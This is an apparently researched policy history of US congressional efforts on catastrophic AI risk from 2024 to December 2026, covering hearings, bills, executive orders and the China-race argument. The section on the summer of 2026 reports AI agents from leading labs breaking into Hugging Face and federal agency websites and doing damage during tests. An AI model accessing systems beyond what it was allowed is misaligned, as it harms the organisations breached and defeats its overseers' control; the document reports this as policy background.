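On 17 September 2024, the week after the House committee's vote, Blumenthal and Hawley's subcommittee heard from Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member; William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher; Margaret Mitchell, who had worked on AI ethics at Google; and David Evan Harris, who had worked on responsible AI at Meta.

Saunders thought AGI could arrive in as little as three years, and said nobody knew how to make sure such systems would be safe and controlled. OpenAI had released its o1 model five days earlier, and he told the senators it was the first to show steps towards a biological weapons risk, because it could help experts plan how to reproduce a known threat. He also said that for long periods OpenAI's security had been so weak that he or hundreds of other engineers could have stolen its most advanced systems. Toner said the public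 underestimated how seriously the companies took AGI, and that many people inside them believed it could lead to human extinction.

These warnings were harder to dismiss as marketing than Altman's had been, because they came from people who had left the companies and wanted closer government oversight of them. The witnesses asked for outside audits and protection for employees who report dangers. Saunders also described poor security that he had seen himself, though his three-year estimate was a forecast that senators could not check.

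The hearing had almost no effect on the year's legislation. The subcommittee had no bill on advanced models before it, the Commerce Committee controlled the bill on the institute, and the election was seven weeks away. On election day, Axios (2024) expected Congress to concentrate on research and development bills and leave bias, disinformation, copyright and jobs to the following year, with catastrophic risk in neither group.

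### The talks that ended with the election

Schumer and Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, had been negotiating an AI package to pass between the election and the end of the Congress. Supporters of the institute had reason for hope. NOTUS's *Republicans and Democrats Hope for a Crumb of AI Legislation* quoted Obernolte as "highly confident" that at least part of his bill would pass, perhaps as part of the yearly defence bill. Rounds argued that one centre at NIST would save every agency from trying to hire its own AI experts. Microsoft, IBM, OpenAI and Anthropic had written to Congress in October in support. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, was less hopeful. "If it doesn't come with more money, it's just noise," he said, and neither chamber's bill included dedicated funding.

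On 10 December Schumer told the Senate that the talks had failed. He said that he and Johnson had agreed the committees should find a way to finish AI legislation by the end of the year, and that they had felt "quite good about that" until the election. Then Senate Republicans "chose to walk away from the bipartisan negotiations" (Congressional Record, 2024). Later in the speech he thanked Young and Rounds and blamed only a handful of Republican senators. This narrower account is probably more accurate, since Axios reported that a few Republican holdouts, including Cruz, had kept several AI bills out of must-pass legislation.

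Republican leaders do not seem to have answered Schumer publicly, so their reasons have to be inferred from what was known about their position. They had just won the Senate, and Axios (2024) pointed out that they had little reason to deal with Democrats when they could wait a few weeks and write the bills themselves. Cruz, who was about to become chairman of the Commerce Committee, had explained in July why he opposed the main bill. Daniel Castro, of the think tank that employed Hodan Omaar, told Roll Call that some Republicans thought the institute's remit was too broad. These three explanations are compatible, and none depends on a view about extinction.

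Young told Axios that nobody had offered "a substantive objection" to the institute bill, and that he was "happy to call it something else" if that helped. But Cruz's objection was substantive. He opposed having any federal body set standards for AI, so renaming the institute could not have satisfied him.

Cantwell formally reported the bill to the full Senate on 18 December, the same day Congress passed the defence bill to which it might have been attached. According to The Lobby's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024*, the AI bill went onto the Senate's calendar that day and stayed there until the Congress ended. Its sponsors did not introduce a new version in the Senate until February 2026 (U.S. Senate, *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*, 2026).

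### The House task force and the defence law

The House had its own bipartisan AI task force, with 24 members led by Obernolte and Ted Lieu, which published its report on 17 December 2024. The report has more than 250 pages and 89 recommendations but no chapter on catastrophic risk, although Lieu had signed the statement on extinction. It covers AI in government, health care, farming, finance and about a dozen other fields, and favours regulating each through the agencies that already oversee it.

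Catastrophic risk comes up mainly in the chapter on open and closed systems. The task force found limited evidence for restricting open models, and recommended that Congress evaluate CBRN threats in light of AI's capabilities and keep monitoring the risks of open models. This was the same narrow version of catastrophic risk that Romney's group had adopted, but without the office or the penalties. The Center for AI Policy complained that two years of work had produced advice to rely on existing laws and keep watching. The center overstated its case when it claimed that every legislative effort on AI had failed, since the defence law contained some AI provisions.

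Sokler, Hecht and colleagues (2024), in *Congress Passes Defense Bill with AI Provisions*, found that the bill's AI provisions did not substantially regulate AI and mostly told defence agencies to start pilot programmes. The final law declared it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a President's decision to use nuclear weapons. The House provision that Lieu and Sara Jacobs had worked on supported the same principle, but the final text is a statement of policy with no penalty or means of enforcement. It was still the only safeguard against an AI catastrophe that Congress enacted that year, and it concerned weapons the government already controlled.

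### Repeal and renaming

Because Congress had not legislated, President Trump could undo most of Biden's AI policy by executive order. He revoked Executive Order 14110 on his first day in office, 20 January 2025. The revocation ended the reporting requirement for developers of the largest models, and the Commerce Department never completed the permanent rule it had proposed in September 2024. Three days later Trump signed another order, which made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Neither order needed a vote in Congress, so the repeal doesn't show whether a majority there agreed with it.

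On 3 June Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, kept the institute but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He announced that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards", although the institute's standards had been voluntary. The centre would still test companies' models by agreement, focusing on what the department called "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It would also assess foreign AI systems and guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

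The official description here also no longer mentioned loss of control. But the administration, though hostile to Biden's policy, had kept a team of government scientists who could test whether a model helps with a pathogen. Part of the institute's work therefore had support in both parties, which suggests that a bill limited to weapons threats might have passed if its sponsors had separated it from Biden's order early enough.

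### Altman's return to the Senate

On 8 May 2025, nearly two years after he asked senators for a licensing agency, Altman testified to the Commerce Committee at a hearing on winning the AI race. Cruz, now the committee's chairman, opened by attacking Biden's order for treating AI as "dangerous and opaque". He called standards a "code word for regulation" and guidance documents "something out of Orwell", according to the IAPP. He promised a light-touch bill of his own that would also prevent "needless state over-regulation". It would be modelled on the internet policy of the 1990s, which several senators had called a mistake in 2023.

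When Cruz asked about a European-style system in which companies need government approval in advance, Altman said it would be "disastrous". He also suggested that the industry could work out the right standards and guardrails on its own, though in 2023 he had wanted an agency to set them.

By Altman's own reasoning, the case for licences had become stronger since 2023. He had meant them to apply as AI approached AGI, and models were far more capable by 2025. He could still have argued that his two positions were consistent, since his earlier proposal had exempted small companies. He may have changed his mind about the risk or about the competence of regulators. He was also speaking to a chairman who had just ridiculed voluntary guidance, and OpenAI had much more to lose from regulation than in 2023.

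Brad Smith, who had supported the Blumenthal–Hawley framework, also came back, and Microsoft's written testimony asked for more public data for training AI. Young discussed a bill on AI literacy. Jerry Moran, the only Republican sponsor of Romney's bill still in the Senate, raised privacy and cybersecurity. Cantwell said she was "all for winning" and regretted that her bills had "kind of got stuck in the lame duck". Much of the rest of the hearing was about chips, data centres and whether export controls hurt American companies. Congress had moved from asking in 2023 whether companies should be free to release the most capable models to asking how the government could help them build those models faster.

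### The vote of 99 to 1

Cruz next tried to restrain the states, which had begun to pass their own AI laws. In May 2025 the House had added a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation to Trump's budget bill. The Senate could pass such a bill by a simple majority, without Democratic votes, but its provisions had to affect federal spending or revenue. Cruz's version therefore let states share in a 500 million dollar AI infrastructure fund only if they gave up regulating AI for ten years (The Texas Tribune, 2025). Cantwell said a loophole in his version would put all 42 billion dollars of federal broadband funding at risk.

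Supporters appealed to rivalry with China. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support* argued that a patchwork of conflicting state laws would hold back developers and that removing it would help the country "beat China in the AI race". It added that states could keep laws that applied to all technology alike, such as privacy and child safety laws. That exception would not have covered a state law requiring developers to test their models for catastrophic risk, because such a law has to single out AI.

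Few of the moratorium's opponents in the Senate had that kind of law in mind. Blackburn, who wanted to protect Tennessee's musicians, negotiated a compromise with Cruz that cut the moratorium to five years and added exceptions. She then abandoned it, saying the text could let Big Tech "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives", according to StateScoop. The Washington Examiner's *State-level AI regulation ban left out of Trump agenda law* reported that pressure from labour groups, state officials and children's privacy advocates defeated the moratorium.

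On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 for Blackburn's amendment to strip the moratorium from the bill. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, cast the only vote against removing it, according to *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down*. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because the moratorium was going to lose once the compromise collapsed, and even Cruz then voted to remove it. The sponsors' earlier failure to assemble a majority is better evidence of opposition, since the Senate had 53 Republicans and the sponsors needed no Democratic votes.

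Within twelve months, senators had let a bill for a voluntary testing institute expire without a floor vote and had refused to stop the states from regulating AI. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, concluded from the vote that "freezing state AI laws without a serious replacement is a political nonstarter". Blackburn had similarly wanted Congress to pass federal laws on children's safety and online privacy before it overrode any state laws. Supporters of a moratorium began planning another attempt almost at once, and they now had a reason to offer federal rules in exchange.

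## The return of catastrophic risk to Congress, September 2025 to December 2026

Three months after the Senate voted to let the states keep their AI laws, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the bill on advanced models that they had wanted to have ready in 2023. It did not leave the Commerce Committee. Congressional interest in catastrophic risk revived only in the summer of 2026, when AI agents from leading laboratories broke into other organisations' computers. Members of both parties then proposed bills faster than Congress could consider them, but neither chamber had passed one by early December 2026.

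### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

The two senators introduced their bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, on 29 September 2025 (U.S. Congress, 2025). It would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up a programme for testing the most advanced AI systems, defined by the computing power used to train them. Developers would have to take part, and could not deploy a system without complying. They would have to hand over a model's code, weights or training data if the department asked, according to the bill-tracking site Policy Soup (2025). LegisLetter (2025), another such site, gives the fine for disobeying as at least $1 million a day.

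The bill keeps only one of the five parts of their 2023 framework, the checking of models, and gives that job to an existing department instead of a new regulator. It also requires tests for loss of control, which the framework never mentioned.

Accounts of the bill differ on whether the department could block a release based on its test results. Nextgov reported that models would stay off the market until they met safety criteria. But Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025), a blog post on the bill, found that it created no power to regulate developers and only required them to supply information. The post still called the bill "a de facto regulatory scheme" that was certain to grow into active regulation. If the blog is right, a company could submit a model that helps with biological weapons and release it even if it did badly on every test.

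Even so, the government would know about the danger, and the department would have to send Congress a detailed recommendation for federal oversight every year. The sponsors had postponed some of the hardest choices of 2023, such as the standard for refusing a licence, until there were test results to base them on. The blog also pointed out that the bill provides no new money, so the tests would have to compete for funding with the department's other work.

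FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill* contrasted the bill with Trump's move away from his predecessor's focus on safety. That policy shift probably hurt the bill's prospects more than any flaw in its drafting. The bill also needed Cruz, the sceptical chairman of the Commerce Committee, to consider it.

### A Pentagon committee on future AI

Congress enacted one measure on AGI that winter, Section 1535 of the NDAA for fiscal year 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025. It required the Secretary of Defense to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), the committee must meet every quarter and report to Congress by 31 January 2027.

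The idea came from Mike Rounds, one of the four senators who wrote the roadmap. In July 2025 he introduced a bill for an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" with the same April deadline (U.S. Congress, 2025). The final law dropped AGI from the committee's name but kept it in its duties. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory, these include writing policies for adopting and governing advanced systems, including ones approaching AGI, and for mitigating their risks. The committee must also forecast how AI will develop and assess adversaries' progress, Lawfare reported.

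The roadmap had asked for a study of AGI, one of its few requests about advanced AI that became a legal duty. That duty requires the Pentagon to plan how to use such systems and guard against them, but requires nothing of the companies building them. The Pentagon does not seem to have announced that it set up the committee on time.

### Executive Order 14409 and the summer's break-ins

The Trump administration preferred to ask companies to cooperate. In Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, Trump asked them to submit their most advanced models for government testing up to 30 days before sharing them with partners. The order rejects what it calls overly burdensome regulation and rules out mandatory licensing before new models are released, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. Even the voluntary review "attracted notable internal pushback", according to Semafor's *AI lobbying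 intensifies around unlikely deal*.

The administration went beyond requests when it forced Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. OpenAI limited access to GPT-5.6 after talks with officials. On 3 August five Democratic senators called this approach "ad hoc and unpredictable" and asked for a law instead, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. They appealed to rivalry with China, arguing that customers who feared losing an American model overnight might switch to a Chinese one.

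The government was therefore already deciding who could use some of the most capable models. A licensing law would have required it to publish its criteria and apply them to every company. The White House had by then prepared a framework for the voluntary tests but had not made its contents public.

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and by late September OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had also accessed the websites of three federal agencies, according to The New Indian Express' *Trump touts AI self-regulation at tech leaders meet*. On 8 September, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic and said the people building AI believed "it could kill us all by the end of the decade", according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). Four days later, Amodei published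 an essay calling for slower development of AI capabilities. Altman, Hassabis and Musk agreed with him, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

Trump responded on 14 September that the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity was a hoax. He also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever wanted regulation that would bankrupt them. Sixteen months after arguing against government approval in the Senate, Altman wanted a slower pace, as did several of his rivals, but Trump told them it was unnecessary.

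### The request for a vote

Hawley opened an investigation into OpenAI on 10 September. He asked for details about Hugging Face and "other incidents of AI models going rogue", according to Scripps News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*. The following week he and Blumenthal wrote to the leaders of Congress that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" and asked for a vote on a bill to test and monitor advanced AI. Solender (2026) links directly to the bill, the Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

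They did not get their vote. The bill was nearly a year old and had never left the Commerce Committee, whose chairman was writing his own bill. In the House, ten members from both parties, including Lieu, Obernolte and Sara Jacobs, asked their leaders to act on "these warning shots before true catastrophes occur". But Speaker Mike Johnson cancelled that week's last day of votes, and the House left for a recess lasting until after the election, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*.

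At a hearing on 30 September, Hawley said he did not know whether AI threatened humanity's existence. He wanted to hold companies accountable instead of hearing "all of this talk about the end of the world, but don't blame us", as MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reported. His examples of harm were a crashed hospital emergency room and a bank whose customers could not get their money.

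This was close to Hawley's position in 2023, when he had preferred lawsuits to a regulator. He now planned a bill that would make developers liable for designing agents recklessly and users liable for deploying them recklessly. It would also let prosecutors charge a company that knew its agents could commit crimes and failed to create reasonable safeguards. Liability works well for break-ins, because a hacked company survives to sue and can often trace the attack. But Hawley still wanted testing, and in an article the day before the hearing he argued on national security grounds for mandatory tests before deployment.

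### A duty of care and a power to block releases

The negotiations with the best chance of producing a law took place elsewhere in the Senate and involved Ted Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and John Thune, who was by now the majority leader. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators might introduce their bill as early as the next week. Nobody had published the bill's text, so the details come from aides and lobbyists who spoke to reporters.

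Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care, meaning a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. The duty would require them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The Commerce Secretary could demand proof that they were doing so and send government auditors to test the products. Reuters said it was unclear what would count as "reasonable".

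The negotiators also wanted to let the government block the release of models it considered unsafe, and to let companies challenge the decision in federal court, according to Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*. Like Romney's 2024 bill, this would be a weaker check than a licence, but it would be the strongest power over domestic models that Republican leaders in the Senate had considered. Much would depend on whether a model stayed off the market while the judge decided, because winning the case would not help the government if the company had already published the weights.

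It was also unclear which dangers the draft covered. Cruz described it as a bill on "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats", the same narrow focus on weapons that Romney's group had chosen in 2024. Klobuchar spoke more broadly of "the greatest risks posed by AI models". The agents that broke into Hugging Face had not built a weapon, so a law limited to Cruz's description could have missed the kind of event that had prompted senators to negotiate.

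The other main provision would stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain risks, including the use of AI to design biological or nuclear weapons. This was narrower than the moratorium the Senate rejected in 2025, but it could weaken state protections against catastrophic risk almost as much, because it would block enforcement of the state laws on the subject. Unlike the moratorium, it would offer federal rules in return.

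On 16 September a coalition of advocacy groups, including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), the Center for AI Safety's political arm and Consumer Reports, wrote to Thune and Schumer that Congress should not eliminate strong state laws "in exchange for weaker federal standards". They asked for binding safety standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further. They also said the most advanced systems posed "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity". The signatories included groups known for their work on consumer rights and children's media, whose support for such a statement would have been hard to imagine during the forums of 2023.

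Thune defended the draft by saying Congress could put guardrails around the most serious threats without "harming our ability to stay ahead in the AI race". Trump made even that position risky for Republicans by saying existing powers were enough, which suggested he would not sign a bill with new rules for AI.

Cruz had already cancelled one committee session on AI before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). By the end of September he and Klobuchar acknowledged that the committee would not act before the election. Cruz said that the two parties had not agreed on the bill and that any committee vote would have to wait for the session after the election, according to Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026). "I'm frustrated by that," he added. By late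 November he was talking about finding common ground in the next Congress.

### Warner's request on the Senate floor

On 29 September, Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass his AI bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that skips committee and debate but fails if a single senator objects. PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms* identifies the bill as the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026, which Warner wrote with Brian Schatz and Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat.

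Under the bill, an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department would set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Developers of frontier models, those at or near the highest capability of their time, would have to give the board access to each new model at least 45 days before release. They would also have to report safety incidents within 30 days, or 72 hours for those posing an imminent threat to national security. Warner told the Senate he had "pared down" the bill as far as possible so it could pass quickly.

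Cruz objected, which ended the attempt. He said Warner's bill gave too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department, and he would prefer a role for "independent judges", according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). He also wanted any federal standards to deal with the patchwork of state laws, and described AI as an economic and ideological race with China. Warner must have expected an objection, but the request put the disagreement on the public record. It also brought a bill on catastrophic AI risk to the Senate floor, which the 2024 bills never reached.

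Trump had lunch that day with the heads of the leading AI companies. Afterwards the White House released a voluntary commitment that he and the executives had signed. It made each company responsible for developing its own technology safely, and said it might make sense to turn the steps into law "over time". Asked why the companies deserved to regulate themselves, Trump replied, "Because they're outstanding people." Johnson had told Fox Business the day before that "hyper-regulation" of AI would lose the race to China.

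### The proposed ban on superintelligence

Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chaired the Congressional Progressive Caucus, proposed much stricter rules. Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the Senate on 23 September, and Casar introduced it in the House the next day. The bill would permanently ban AI that surpasses people in most fields or can take actions that could destroy or disempower humanity.

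The bill would also pause the development of advanced AI. The House version generally covers systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order, and would let a new Secretary of Artificial Intelligence adjust the threshold every year. Companies could not train, modify or fine-tune such systems, or deploy any they had not yet released, until the new department was fully staffed and had written its safety rules. People who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, and others could face a ten-year ban from the industry.

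After the pause, companies would have to submit plans before developing an advanced system and get the department's approval before deploying it. This was again a licensing regime, but stronger than the one Blumenthal and Hawley had outlined because it would begin before training. The department could therefore catch a model that was dangerous while still in the laboratory.

The bill's drafting also creates problems. The pause would last until a department is fully staffed, which depends on the President nominating its leaders and Congress paying for them. A single unfilled post could prolong the pause for years. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the ability to deceive people, modify their own functions or help design weapons of mass destruction.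 Existing chatbots can deceive people to some degree, so regulators would have to decide how much deception counts.

Sanders and Casar revived the shared-threat framing that had almost disappeared from Senate proposals by the end of 2024. They wanted the new department to work with the State Department on international agreements to ban superintelligence. Sanders also urged Trump to discuss limits with China's president, Xi Jinping, who was visiting Washington that week. Trump told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and that he opposed a "globalist scheme" to control AI.

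Some supporters of regulation thought the ban went too far. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, which had signed the coalition letter, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach". Senators and representatives were now sponsoring a pause with no fixed end, three years after the May 2023 Senate hearing at which nobody had been willing to defend a six-month one. Their bill had little chance in a Republican Congress.

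### What the House proposed

The main House bill was the FRONTIER Act, by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan. It would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security, who could license independent organisations to assess developers' practices, rather than license the models themselves. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model that presented "an imminent catastrophic risk", even if it was still in development or used only internally. Romney's bill had left out models that a company used only internally. In the summer's incidents, agents had done damage during tests, before any customer could use them.

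Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, proposed the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require developers of advanced systems to maintain a way to shut those systems down, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents. Like the "safety brakes" that Blumenthal had asked about in July 2023, the switch would not shut down copies on somebody else's computer.

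| Measure | Main sponsors | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | Hawley, Blumenthal | In the Senate Commerce Committee since September 2025 |
| Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar draft | Thune, Cruz, Klobuchar | Talks stalled in September with no published text |
| AI Risk Management and Security Act | Warner, Schatz, Kim | Cruz blocked passage by unanimous consent |
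| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493, H.R. 10538) | Sanders, Casar | In the Senate Commerce Committee and the House Oversight Committee |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Obernolte, Trahan | Before the House; Trahan was rewriting it |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu, Nathaniel Moran | Before the House |

Every bill in the table would lapse when the Congress ended in January 2027, and Trahan was already preparing for that. Her new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, and would add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

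Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published a framework on 7 October for addressing "catastrophic" AI risks (Grande, 2026, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). The framework would require developers to report the loss of control over autonomous agents. This was a considerable change from her 2024 bill, which had relied on whatever companies volunteered, and she was the senator best placed to lead the committee in 2027.

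### The midterms and the data centres

The Democrats won both chambers in the elections of 3 November, with 56 of the 100 Senate seats and at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173. More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. Crowell & Moring cite 56 per cent, apparently from the same poll.

That figure is weaker evidence about catastrophic risk than it seems, because the question combined AI with data centres. Many communities were worried about the centres' effect on electricity bills, water and land, and a voter could strongly oppose a nearby data centre without having thought about extinction. Voters also approved more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres, but there was no comparable number of ballot measures about testing AI models.

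Congress also responded faster to concerns about data centres than to catastrophic risk. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bipartisan bill on federal permits, which included protections for people whose electricity costs rise because of data centres. No bill on catastrophic risk had received such a vote. The two concerns overlap in places. William Lawrence, a Michigan Democrat who won a House seat by campaigning against local data centres, also wanted a pause on AI development. But rules on electricity and water would not require a company to test whether its model could help build a weapon or escape the company's control.

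An AP-NORC poll in September provides better evidence about the larger fear. In it, 64 per cent of Americans said AI was developing "too fast". Most Americans also wanted the government to make keeping AI under human control a priority, according to WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*. People who answered "too fast" may have been worried about losing jobs as well as losing control of AI, so only the second finding comes close to measuring support for action on catastrophic risk. That finding does not show how many people would change their vote over the issue.

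The new majorities could hold hearings and set the agenda, but they could not make law alone. If all 56 Senate Democrats supported a bill, they would need four Republicans to end debate and eleven to override a veto. An override would also need about 30 House Republicans. This made Hawley, Cruz and Obernolte valuable partners, though they disagreed about what a law should do.

Before the old Congress ended, its most promising AI measure was again about China. Johnson and Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, both supported adding limits on chip exports to the annual defence bill.

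### A new committee or the old ones

Democrats also disagreed about who should write an AI law. John Hickenlooper of Colorado, who had attended part of the last Insight Forum, wanted to bring the work together in a select committee, a special panel outside the standing committees. "There's a perception that we haven't done anything," he said in WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, who was challenging Schumer for the Democratic leadership, supported a joint committee of both chambers because AI affected so many areas.

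Senators who chaired committees, or expected to, were less enthusiastic. Ron Wyden, who was about to chair the Finance Committee, wanted to see the specifics, and Sanders, who expected to chair the committee on health and labour, did not immediately endorse the idea. Cruz said that taking AI away from the existing committees "makes no sense". In the House, Lieu had privately proposed a select committee to Democratic leaders, and Jeffries had declined to rule one out, but some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against it to protect their jurisdictions.

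No single committee was responsible for catastrophic risk in 2023, and a select committee could have filled that role. But if it could only hold hearings and make recommendations, the standing committees would still have decided which bills reached the floor, as they had after the roadmap.

Schumer's record became an issue in the leadership race. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) argued that by holding the 2023 forums in private, he had left the press and public with little understanding of the proposals or the need to act, and that this had contributed to the failure of the bills that followed. But the AI Safety Institute bill failed even though the Commerce Committee had debated it in public.

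On 1 December Senate Democrats re-elected Schumer as their leader over Van Hollen. His spokeswoman had promised "comprehensive legislation" on AI's risks to national security, workers and consumers that would keep America "at the forefront of innovation", and said he was working on it with incoming committee heads. Schumer had not said whether he wanted a new one.

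## Whether competition with China closed the opening

A common explanation for the Senate's inaction is that competition with China crowded out the warning about catastrophic AI risk. Transformer's 2026 article *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* makes this case at length. It traces how technology companies used the idea of a race with China to ask for military contracts, export controls and lighter regulation. It draws on a paper that the article's author wrote with the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and two others. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

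Responsible Statecraft's *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'* claimed in 2024 that rhetoric about beating China had already led to "a near total block" on meaningful federal legislation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how this could happen when people frame a policy choice as a matter of security. A choice that may have several legitimate answers then becomes a yes-or-no question about national survival.

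At its strongest, the explanation has four premises:

1. A bipartisan coalition on China already had money, committees and yearly bills before 2023.
2. AI fell within that coalition's subject.
3. Its members saw restraint on American companies as a gift to China.
4. They therefore dropped the warnings about catastrophe or restated them as national security.

If all four are true, senators could vote for speed without refuting the warning, even if they found it plausible.

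### The coalition and the people in it

The coalition did exist, and Schumer and Young were part of it before the Insight Forums began. The morning after the first forum, Young said he wanted American values in the technology rather than those of the Chinese Communist Party, according to the Office of Senator Todd Young's *Young Joins CNBC’s Squawk Box to Discuss AI Insight Forum* (2023). Beacon Global Strategies reported that after the second forum, Schumer, Young and Rounds listed the need to outcompete China among the points on which both parties agreed.

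In April 2023, a month before Altman testified, an Armed Services subcommittee led by Joe Manchin, a West Virginia Democrat, held a hearing on AI and defence. According to Fox News, Shyam Sankar of Palantir questioned the wisdom of "ceding our nascent advantage", and Josh Lospinoso, who ran the defence technology company Shift5, said a pause was impractical.

But the third witness, RAND president Jason Matheny, told the same subcommittee that the government should require licences for new models. He also wanted tight limits on exports of AI technology and on open models that people might misuse, according to a copy of the Fox report in the Mammoth Times. So one of the coalition's own committees heard a licensing proposal, presented as a national security measure, before the Judiciary Committee heard one.

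Matheny had researched existential risk at Oxford and worked at the NSCAI. Transformer names him among a handful of people whose work led to the October 2022 controls on China's access to chips, and reports that worry about AGI was part of the motive. If so, some of the people most concerned about catastrophe had helped create the China policy, and the coalition did not simply push them aside.

Other members of the coalition were also open to regulation. Michael Bennet wanted a federal commission for digital platforms. He spoke at CSIS's *Global Technology Competition in the Age of AI* about slowing China's technological progress, and Young said their views were closely aligned. Because members could still want a new regulator, the coalition's existence alone does not explain why Congress did not create one.

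### The reasons senators gave

Some members of Congress cited China as their reason for rejecting restraint. When the pause letter made the news in March 2023, Rounds objected that the United States would stop while China carried on, according to Fox News' *Elon Musk, tech leaders call for major halt to AI systems*. He thought this could leave the country at a "six months to a year disadvantage" unless Beijing showed evidence that it would stop too. Jay Obernolte, who later led the House task force on AI, said adversaries would certainly continue.

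Rounds and Obernolte were both rejecting a pause, the measure to which the objection about China applies most strongly. If one country halts for six months and its rival does not, it loses about six months. Requiring a licence for a few of the largest models might delay a company much less, particularly if it was going to run the tests anyway. Both men later sponsored measures on advanced AI, so their argument about China did not make them oppose every safeguard.

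Ted Cruz used competition with China as an argument against AI regulation in general. His statement for a September 2023 hearing, published by the Senate Commerce Committee as *AI Has Opportunity to Improve Lives, Spur Economic Growth, and Create New Jobs*, said Congress could not enact a regime that "slows down innovation and lets China get ahead of us". He had already listed licensing and a new agency among the "extremely onerous" proposals he opposed. This is the most direct evidence that competition with China helped close the opening, since Cruz later helped keep the AI Safety Institute bill out of must-pass legislation. When the committee voted on that bill in July 2024, he said China was happy to sit back while Congress handicapped the American industry, according to the committee.

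Cruz brought up China near the end of his 2023 statement, after several other objections to new rules. He said that AI was computer code and "not a murderous robot", that the internet had flourished because the government left it alone, that new rules would burden start-ups, that existing laws already covered many uses, and that Congress understood too little to do more good than harm. He had given that last reason in July, when he told Fox News that he opposed Schumer's effort. With so many other objections, he would probably have opposed licences even if China had no AI industry.

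Steve Scalise, the Republican majority leader, said his party would not support meaningful AI regulation because it wanted to preserve American dominance, according to Responsible Statecraft. His statement mattered because Republicans controlled the House, but it was apparently not binding, since a House committee still approved a bill on the institute and Speaker Johnson negotiated with Schumer over an AI package.

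The sponsors and leaders who wanted some regulation gave reasons other than China for the delay. At the launch of the roadmap, Schumer spoke of "outcompeting China" to justify the 32 billion dollars. *Senate AI group punts on regulation* (Lazzaro, 2024) reported that he gave the New York Times a different explanation for the lack of rules: AI was "changing too quickly" and his group had not wanted to rush. When Roll Call asked Romney about his framework, he blamed the slowness of the Senate and the election year. Politicians do not always give their real reasons, but neither man had much cause to hide a concern about China, because standing up to China was popular in both parties.

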